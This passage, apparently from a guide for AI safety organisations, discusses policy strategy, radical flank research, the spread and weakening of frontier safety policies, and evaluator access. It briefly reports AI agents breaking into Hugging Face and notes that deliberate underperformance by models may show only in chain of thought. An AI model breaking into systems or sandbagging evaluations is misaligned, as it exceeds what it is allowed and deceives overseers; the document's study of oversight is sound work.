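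Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that this window had been too small for advocates' ambitions. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from frontier models, Biden's order was in danger, and the European law was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to AI. Leicht argued that rules for systems that do not yet exist have immediate drawbacks, while their benefits come later and go unnoticed. Warnings had also reduced the advocates' credibility. Some officials came to believe that AI-assisted pathogens were a more urgent danger than the evidence then showed, and they trusted the advocates less when the evidence arrived. The opponents of SB 1047 had also got to know one another and would organise faster next time.

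He would have used the window for institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which built expertise and met little resistance, and put off binding rules until the risks were more tangible. He admitted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first as warnings.

A warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report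 incidents, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down.

Part of Leicht's verdict still holds. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The breach drew attention to AI risk without any help from advocates, much as Leicht had expected medium-sized accidents to do. The opposition also came back. Zvi complains in *AI #179 Part 2* that critics said the new bill would kill open models (those that anyone can download), which was the old charge against SB 1047.

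But Zvi, who had not yet read the bill in full, describes its core as a federal version of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The early push for binding rules that Leicht thought premature led to these state laws, which gave Congress a proposal to use when it next had a chance to legislate. Had advocates concentrated on institutions, Congress might have had much less to copy. The institutions did less well than Leicht hoped. On Zvi's reading, the bill would give enforcement to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and leave out CAISI, the successor to the American safety institute that Leicht had praised.

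That July, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also published a more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the United States and China could jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described it as a bit like a fairy tale because it needs leaders who set aside politics and greed. In Kingdon's terms, it is a finished proposal without the political conditions for its adoption. Work on it could still be useful, since proposals can wait years for those conditions, but an organisation with six months of funding probably should not devote all its resources to it.

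### A worked comparison

Suppose an organisation can afford one project next year. It could try to get a developer to add a test to its frontier safety policy, or try to get the same test into a state bill. It could compare them by multiplying three guesses: the chance that the decision is open, the chance that the organisation changes it if it is open, and the chance that the change lasts. The figures in the table are invented.

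| Project | Open | Changed | Lasts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| State bill | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.041 |
| Company policy, made more durable | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.048 |

The company is twice as likely to be revising its policy as the legislature is to take up a bill. But the company can rewrite its policy at any time, while repealing a law takes another vote, so the policy's chance of lasting is put at only 0.5. Overall, the bill scores about a third higher. The two projects would score the same if the policy's chance of lasting were 0.675. If the organisation could raise it to 0.8, perhaps by getting the developer to promise the test in contracts with large customers, the policy would score higher.

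Pre-emption could also reverse the order. According to Zvi, the FRONTIER Act would permanently displace state laws on the same subject. If the organisation thought such a law had a good chance of passing, it would have to lower the state bill's 0.9, and below two-thirds the company policy would rank higher even in its original form.

The calculation leaves out effort and the size of the benefit. If the bill took twice as much staff time, its score for the same effort would fall to about 0.020. Nobody can make guesses like these to within a third, so a lead of a third means little. The calculation is useful for showing which guess the choice depends on. Here it is durability, so a week spent asking lawyers about pre-emption would be a sensible start to the year.

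### Cooperation or opposition

After picking a decision to influence, an organisation has to choose between helping the people who make it (an inside strategy) and putting pressure on them (an outside strategy). A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* argued for pressure, saying that people who believe a course of action will kill everyone must say so, and may sometimes have to shame those who pursue it.

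The argument intensified in October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Zvi quotes him in a reply, Alexander used the term for three demands on those who take the risk seriously: that companies stop building frontier AI whatever their competitors do, that employees quit even if their job is safety research, and that countries restrict AI even if others keep racing.

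Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees on, including governments. He calls this Plan A, after the AI Futures Project's document, and thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises it in four steps: the careful companies extend their lead, agree to pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Alexander believes that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, and that careless people will finish first if the careful ones stop or resign. He therefore thinks advocates should pursue Plan A without undermining Plan C.

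In an exchange with Oliver Habryka that Zvi reprints, Alexander estimated a 25% chance overall that AI ends in catastrophe, but thought a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Habryka found it extremely wild to expect a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months to be able to solve the problem on its own.

Zvi starts from the opposite presumption, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would build it" is not one. He accepts that Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so many of the futures that go well would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world should work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, but doubts that every person or group has to do both. He disputes that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C, and expects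 moderate calls to help both plans.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares it to the crude nationalism of some American technologists. He says both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He would rather people acted in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, but every company in a race can claim to be the careful one.

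Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that he too wants bargains from which everyone gains, but that the better side shouldn't have to surrender when bargaining fails. Alexander considers war evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace replies with a different analogy, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too.

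The two analogies differ in how dangerous it is for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory would not in itself destroy anything Ukrainians want to keep, but the second militia's coup is what the government is trying to prevent. Alexander's analogy will seem closer to people who think a careful company could probably make superintelligence safe, and Pace's to those who think it probably couldn't.

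A third stance treats developers as ordinary firms that will be only as safe as profit, law and reputation require. *Same Song, New Ticker* reads Anthropic's recent announcements this way. The company delayed a training run that outsiders cannot see, but released its revenue-earning products as usual. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although the post acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, goes further and claims that Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials much the same about existential risk as OpenAI's do. He offers no record of these conversations and tells readers to ask for themselves. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply opposes regulation.

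The strict version of this view does not easily explain some of the sacrifices companies have made. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks that summer. But Rodriguez adds that the people who tested the resulting model, Astra, told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Ordinary firms also make sacrifices to protect their reputations. It is sensible for a safety organisation to ask for things it can check and to support laws that don't depend on good intentions, even if the company's intentions are excellent.

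### What the disagreement turns on

If governments could realistically agree on a pause, the case for Plan C would be much weaker. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report from a working group led by the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, which concluded that a pause of at least ten years is feasible. Under its proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are practical only for running approved ones. The new chips would eventually replace most or all of the existing stock, and even a thief would gain little by stealing them.

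The group assumed, however, that world leaders would prefer a pause if they could trust others to keep it. Alexander's doubts are mostly about this assumption. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan, and the leaders of both countries would have to want it. The report does not show that anyone will agree to a pause, but it is still useful to advocates because an official can no longer dismiss a pause simply by saying that nobody could verify it.

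A company could also pause without waiting for a treaty. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of this idea. In Irving's version, a developer halts its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. It would lose some weeks or months of its lead but stay in the race. Irving also thinks pausing may be easier for a company than promising to pause if others do, because such a promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Alexander's main objection is much weaker against this kind of pause, although the company would still have to decide how long to wait.

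The sides also disagree about whether a safety-minded leader improves the other companies. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses the competition for staff and customers to spread them. Zvi objects that this strategy also has Anthropic racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals hurry. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set a good example from second place. Alexander himself once criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, observing that OpenAI could not claim to have been avoiding a race, because its creation had probably started one against DeepMind. OpenAI, too, began as a company that would protect the world from AI. This one precedent doesn't prove that Anthropic will go the same way, but it gives outsiders reason not to assume that a company's founding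 purpose will last.

Insiders may be able to keep their influence by threatening to resign. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that refusing a safety job slows nobody down, because an equally good engineer who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. He adds that an employee who has announced in advance what would make them quit has more effect by resigning than an outsider has by never joining. Alexander's follow-up, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, suggests organising. He thinks the company would have to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, since each is worth tens of millions of dollars and almost impossible to replace.

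These two arguments for staying partly conflict. A threat to leave is weak if other engineers can easily fill the job, but if nobody else can, quitting slows the company down, as the advocates of quitting say. Both arguments could be right about different people, because junior applicants could be easy to replace while a few senior researchers are not. The senior researchers' bargaining power may also be temporary, because it depends on their scarcity and the companies are trying to automate AI research.

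*What just happened?* argues that influence can also be lost more subtly. People inside the companies easily persuaded themselves that whatever work suited them was also good for safety, it says, and the wider community became extremely afraid of criticising the companies in public. Insiders can also lose their jobs. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi recounts that in one week of October 2026 the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned in protest and the company fired three safety researchers. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an organisation that relies on friends inside a developer needs another plan for when they leave.

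An organisation can choose a stance without settling all of this. One that needs unreleased models for its work has to cooperate with the companies to some extent, and one that wants a company to stop altogether has little to offer it in a private meeting. But what these two kinds of organisation do affects each other.

### Radical flanks

Cooperative organisations often fear that campaigners will discredit them, and campaigners often reply that they make the cooperative organisations look reasonable. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found the helpful effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which showed that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose in the 1960s as militant groups became prominent. But the whole cause was gaining attention in those years, so the moderates might have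 raised more money anyway.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg avoided that problem by running two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). They registered their predictions for the second experiment in advance. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the second group's tactics and demands varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, but radical demands did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast with the group using radical tactics, and participants identified with it more.

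That last result casts doubt on the popular argument in AI safety that calls to halt all frontier training make a request for outside testing look modest. In the experiments, the moderates benefited from radical tactics rather than radical demands. PauseAI's demands are radical, but its marches are peaceful. The experiments are also limited, because they only recorded what people said just after reading about movements that most of them already knew. A legislator or a developer's managers might react differently, and people who have barely heard of AI safety may not distinguish between its groups.

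Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The change is small, and because the study had no comparison group, something else that month could have caused it.

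In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments that extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that they did not generally benefit from an armed group fighting for the same cause. If anything, armed groups harmed these campaigns by discouraging ordinary people from taking part.

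On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. It had a strategic reason to do so as well as a moral one, since moderates can gain from a contrast with radicals only if the public can tell them apart.

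## Writing rules that companies and governments adopt

A safety organisation that cannot compel anyone to adopt its rules can make them easier to adopt by writing them out in full. A company asked only to "take safety seriously" has to work out what that would involve, whereas an organisation that supplies a finished document has already done most of that work. A manager can mark a few changes and pass the document to the lawyers, and a legislator's aide with two weeks to prepare a bill can copy whole clauses.

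A draft also sets the terms of the negotiation. If it contains thresholds, people tend to argue about where they should be and seldom about whether to have any. Anyone can copy a text without the author's permission, so it can reach companies and parliaments that would never have dealt with the author directly, though they can also leave out the parts they dislike.

### The life cycle of a norm

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a few states to adopt a new standard. They need a name for the problem, a way of presenting it that makes inaction look wrong, and an organisation to speak from. They usually have to get the standard into specific written rules before it can spread further.

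A cascade starts when enough states have joined, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third. Which states join also matters, because a ban on landmines achieves little if the countries that produce them don't join. Once the cascade starts, governments join largely because their peers have and they want to look respectable. About 60 states supported the landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Internalisation follows, in which professional training, law and office routine turn the standard into a habit, until people stop debating whether to follow it. In democracies, for example, few people still argue about whether women should vote.

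Many norms never get past the first stage. In AI, a third of all frontier developers would be only two or three companies, so which companies adopt a norm matters more than how many do. If OpenAI ignored a norm, it would protect nobody from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's competitors would have a reason to drop it.

### From a non-profit's web page to state law

METR developed the responsible scaling policy, the earliest kind of frontier safety policy, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September of that year, describes a document in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR listed five components:

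- limits, the test results that would mean it is unsafe to go on;
- protections, the safeguards that the developer needs in the meantime;
- evaluation, the procedure for noticing early that a model is approaching a limit;
- response, including a readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check and criticise what the developer does.

It supplied sample wording for each of them.

In METR's example, if tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would need reliable ways to stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from being stolen. If it couldn't reliably stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing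 models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that stops development only when tests find something dangerous. METR credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

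Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. However, METR had been consulting companies before then, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach. Adopters rarely name their source so plainly, so this is one of the better-documented cases of influence in the field.

Anthropic copied the conditional structure and the promise to pause. It also included a danger that METR studied, "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. Anthropic itself added a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. It defined the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In October 2024 it downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold that required stronger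 safeguards to a "checkpoint" that required more testing, because it no longer thought early forms of this ability called for ASL-3 protection.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks involved testing models against levels of dangerous capability, but neither used METR's name for the policy. DeepMind described its first version as exploratory and planned to implement it by early 2025. Anthropic (2026) says its example encouraged both companies. The British government had also pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Its technology secretary was already talking about responsible scaling that September.

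In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that these frameworks would share the core elements of the existing policies, which are thresholds for unacceptable risk and measures to stay below them. The commitments extended the norm well beyond three companies, but they let each company choose its own thresholds and included no penalty for missing the deadline. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar commitments at home. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, including Anthropic.

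The European Union was the first to attach legal consequences. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Signatories must adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", which is essentially a frontier safety policy. The drafters added elements that companies had mostly avoided. In the second draft, for example, they asked for estimates of when a model might reach each level of risk and for descriptions of how the harm would occur. Signing is voluntary, but the European AI Office can enforce the duties in the Act.

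California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law defines an unacceptable level of risk. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act does not include it.

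The table follows METR's most demanding idea, the pause, through these texts.

| Text | Date | What the developer does if its safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal | September 2023 | Pauses, unless rivals' progress makes pausing more dangerous |
| Anthropic, version 1 | September 2023 | Pauses, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Does not release a model rated "high" risk or develop one rated "critical" any further |
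| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Puts the model on hold or takes extra precautions |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | In the extreme, does not develop or release the model |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 2025 | Does whatever its own framework says |
| Anthropic, version 3 | February 2026 | Delays only in certain competitive situations |

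### Anthropic withdraws its promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten policy that dropped its promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky, who had helped METR word the original idea, led the rewrite at Anthropic.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

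Thresholds had also proved much vaguer in practice than on paper. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. In 2023 the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this uncertain persuaded few of them.

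Anthropic added that American politics had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that security able to withstand the world's most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

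Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

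How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. METR's proposal had included an exception for developers whose rivals raced ahead. Anthropic's first version allowed one only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Its second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise had been conditional all along, although Anthropic let people believe otherwise. They still think the starting point has changed, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors' safeguards lagged behind to weaker ones that it strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

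Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider, telling it that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as replacing hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He appreciated the honesty and thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first but warmed to it, mainly because of the Risk Reports. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the reports, and they think that, given its own argument, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

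Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. Version 3 is hard to reconcile with that promise, but a company that sets its own thresholds can always argue that it has not crossed them.

The difference between the old and new policies soon had practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on how fast its work was advancing and on the models it expected to build next, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The 2025 version of the policy would have required security against state-backed thieves for a model that crossed roughly this line. Version 3 only recommends such security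 to the industry, and commits Anthropic itself to outside review and to work on the goals in its roadmap.

Even so, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model's training later that month. Amodei said that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a different step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In either case, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, nine months after giving up its general promise to do so.

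### A norm or only its paperwork

Some of what METR proposed has become routine. The leading developers test for dangerous capabilities before major releases and publish the rules they say they follow, and California and the European Union now expect them to. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel through which staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic also says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy's ASL-3 standard required them, and that some competitors then introduced similar filters. This is the company's own account, but anyone who uses the models can see the filters working.

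The rules have also tended to change when they became inconvenient. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so its teams would not have to rush. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Each change has a sensible explanation, and the three-day delay probably endangered nobody.

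In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years, but each safe landing made it seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think an AI company could likewise complete every step of its scaling policy and still drift towards disaster, because developers write, carry out and enforce these policies themselves. All their cases are famous disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

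Companies seem to have internalised the duty to test their models and explain themselves, but not the duty to stop. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, people no longer debate a norm they have internalised, whereas Anthropic debated the general duty to pause and decided against it. The delay in November shows that its managers still consider stopping reasonable. But a norm should also constrain managers who would rather not stop, and the delay is no evidence that this one would.

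### Did voluntary policies delay the law?

Critics expected trouble with scaling policies from the beginning. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first addressed to the governments preparing for the November 2023 summit, sets out ControlAI's objections. Companies in other dangerous industries have to show that their plans are safe before they go ahead, whereas a scaling policy lets development continue until a test shows danger, and nobody has tests for every danger. Nobody outside the company enforces the policy, and the exception for reckless rivals lets the company decide when to ignore it. ControlAI also objected that adequate safeguards did not exist for the most capable systems. Miotti quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who coined "clean coal".

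Anthropic later conceded much of this. When it explained version 3, it said that the science of testing could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It withdrew its promise because of competition, as Miotti had feared a company might. The paper was less accurate in claiming that scaling policies need not specify what happens after a dangerous result, since METR had asked for that. In October 2024, Anthropic partly answered the complaint about the burden of proof when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds.

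*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defended the policies that October. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, so he was not a neutral judge. He argued that people who demanded a pause had no coherent proposal, whereas a scaling policy was concrete and a necessary first step. METR made the related argument that companies' experience with voluntary policies would show regulators which tests and safeguards worked. After readers complained that METR seemed to be offering an alternative to law, it edited its page on 26 October to say it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future".

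Legislators used the voluntary policies in writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, which all require some version of the document METR had described two years earlier. None of the jurisdictions adopted Miotti's alternatives, which included a global cap on the computing power used to train a model and a single international consortium for the most advanced research. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so the voluntary policies were probably not the main obstacle to stricter law there.

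A legislator who starts from a company's own policy will find it easiest to require what companies already do. California and New York made disclosure compulsory but left developers to decide whether to stop. The same companies can then argue that Congress should go no further. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists several complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, including that Anthropic's draft federal bill would displace significant parts of state law. Amodei's reply listed points of his own, including Anthropic's support for SB 53. He has since called for regulators to have the power to block the release and training of dangerous models, which goes much further than any of these laws.

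On balance, the defenders were right that a text companies had already tried would be easier to turn into law, though the critics correctly predicted which parts would be kept. An organisation writing the next such text should assume that legislators will copy the reporting duties but drop the duty to stop, unless someone campaigns for it separately.

### Drafting a text that lasts

A vague threshold is easy to agree to, but it leaves room for dispute over whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Pistillo notes that reasonable people could disagree about what that means. British government guidance recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Thresholds that include numbers can still be unclear. Anthropic defined one threshold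 as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Within weeks, it had to explain that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Even after that, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

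Precise tests also go out of date, as Anthropic's biology tests did. Pistillo suggests breaking each dangerous ability into the smaller skills that a model would need first, and having a standards body maintain the list. A company's policy could then refer to the list, and the standards body could update it without changing the policy. Whichever method the drafter chooses, the text should state what happens when the evidence is unclear. A simple rule would require the developer to act as if its model has crossed the threshold until it can show otherwise. Anthropic says it has done this in unclear cases, but a drafter should not count on every company doing so voluntarily.

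The power to amend a policy matters as much as its contents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In 2023 METR asked that changes be neither rushed nor opaque. Anthropic publishes its reasons and a list of changes, but it need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a change too late to object. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, lists four amendments made less than five months after version 3.

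A drafter could ask for a month's public notice before a rule changes. California's 30-day rule is weaker, because the developer publishes its reasons after making the change. The drafter could also ask for tougher conditions on loosening a rule than on tightening it. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have a veto over any change that weakens a safeguard. This is plausible because in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers.

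The hardest task is ensuring that those who adopt a policy lose something if they abandon it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which developers would record what they will do in specified emergencies. They could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Government contracts or access to public computing power could depend on the quality of their plans. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because fixed triggers reduce their managers' freedom and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators.

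A heavy penalty for breaking a promise can also lead companies to promise less. After California made safety frameworks enforceable, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Calvin considers it weaker than the voluntary policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. A large bond would also make a company more reluctant to admit that its model had crossed a threshold, so somebody other than the company should decide whether it has.

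Having several parties adopt a rule offers some protection against its removal, even without a bond. Anthropic could remove the promise to pause from its own policy at a single board meeting, but it had also signed the European code, which allows it to proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Anthropic makes that judgement itself but has to defend it to an office that can fine it.

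## Gaining access as an independent evaluator

A developer that writes its own safety policy usually also judges whether it has complied. An outside evaluator who wants to check needs access to the developer's models, documents and staff, and has to negotiate for it unless the law requires developers to grant it.

### What each side gains

Developers benefit from independent evaluation because few people will take a company's word that its product is safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material in confidence and publish their conclusions. They may also notice things the developer has missed, a benefit described in OpenAI's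 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The evaluator gains information it could not produce itself. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

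The developer normally has the stronger position, because an uninvited evaluator can study only what is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR made without company involvement. METR could do this because anyone can download those models, but it could not do the same with an unreleased OpenAI model.

A serious incident weakens the developer's bargaining position because people trust its assurances less. A competitor's promise of access can also weaken it, since refusing then looks like concealment. The evaluator can strengthen its own position by being willing to leave or to publish a list of what the company would not show it. It can also remove the developer's best excuse for refusing access by showing that it protects confidential material. METR (2026), for example, says it restricts most services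 to approved devices and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to work on.

### The terms to negotiate

The evaluator has to settle which models it will see, and at what stage. In 2025 OpenAI's default was to share models that it intended to release or that were ready for release. An evaluator who accepts this will miss whatever happens while the company uses a more capable model internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, which designed the exercise as a periodic check on each company, independent of its release dates. The version also matters, because a tester may not be able to tell whether a model with all its usual safeguards lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. Testers also want the model's chain of thought, the text in which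 it reasons before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that deliberate underperformance may show only there.

Without internal documents, an evaluator has to trust the company's summary of its own evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and decided that this part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. A reader who saw only the survey's headline result could hardly have made these objections.

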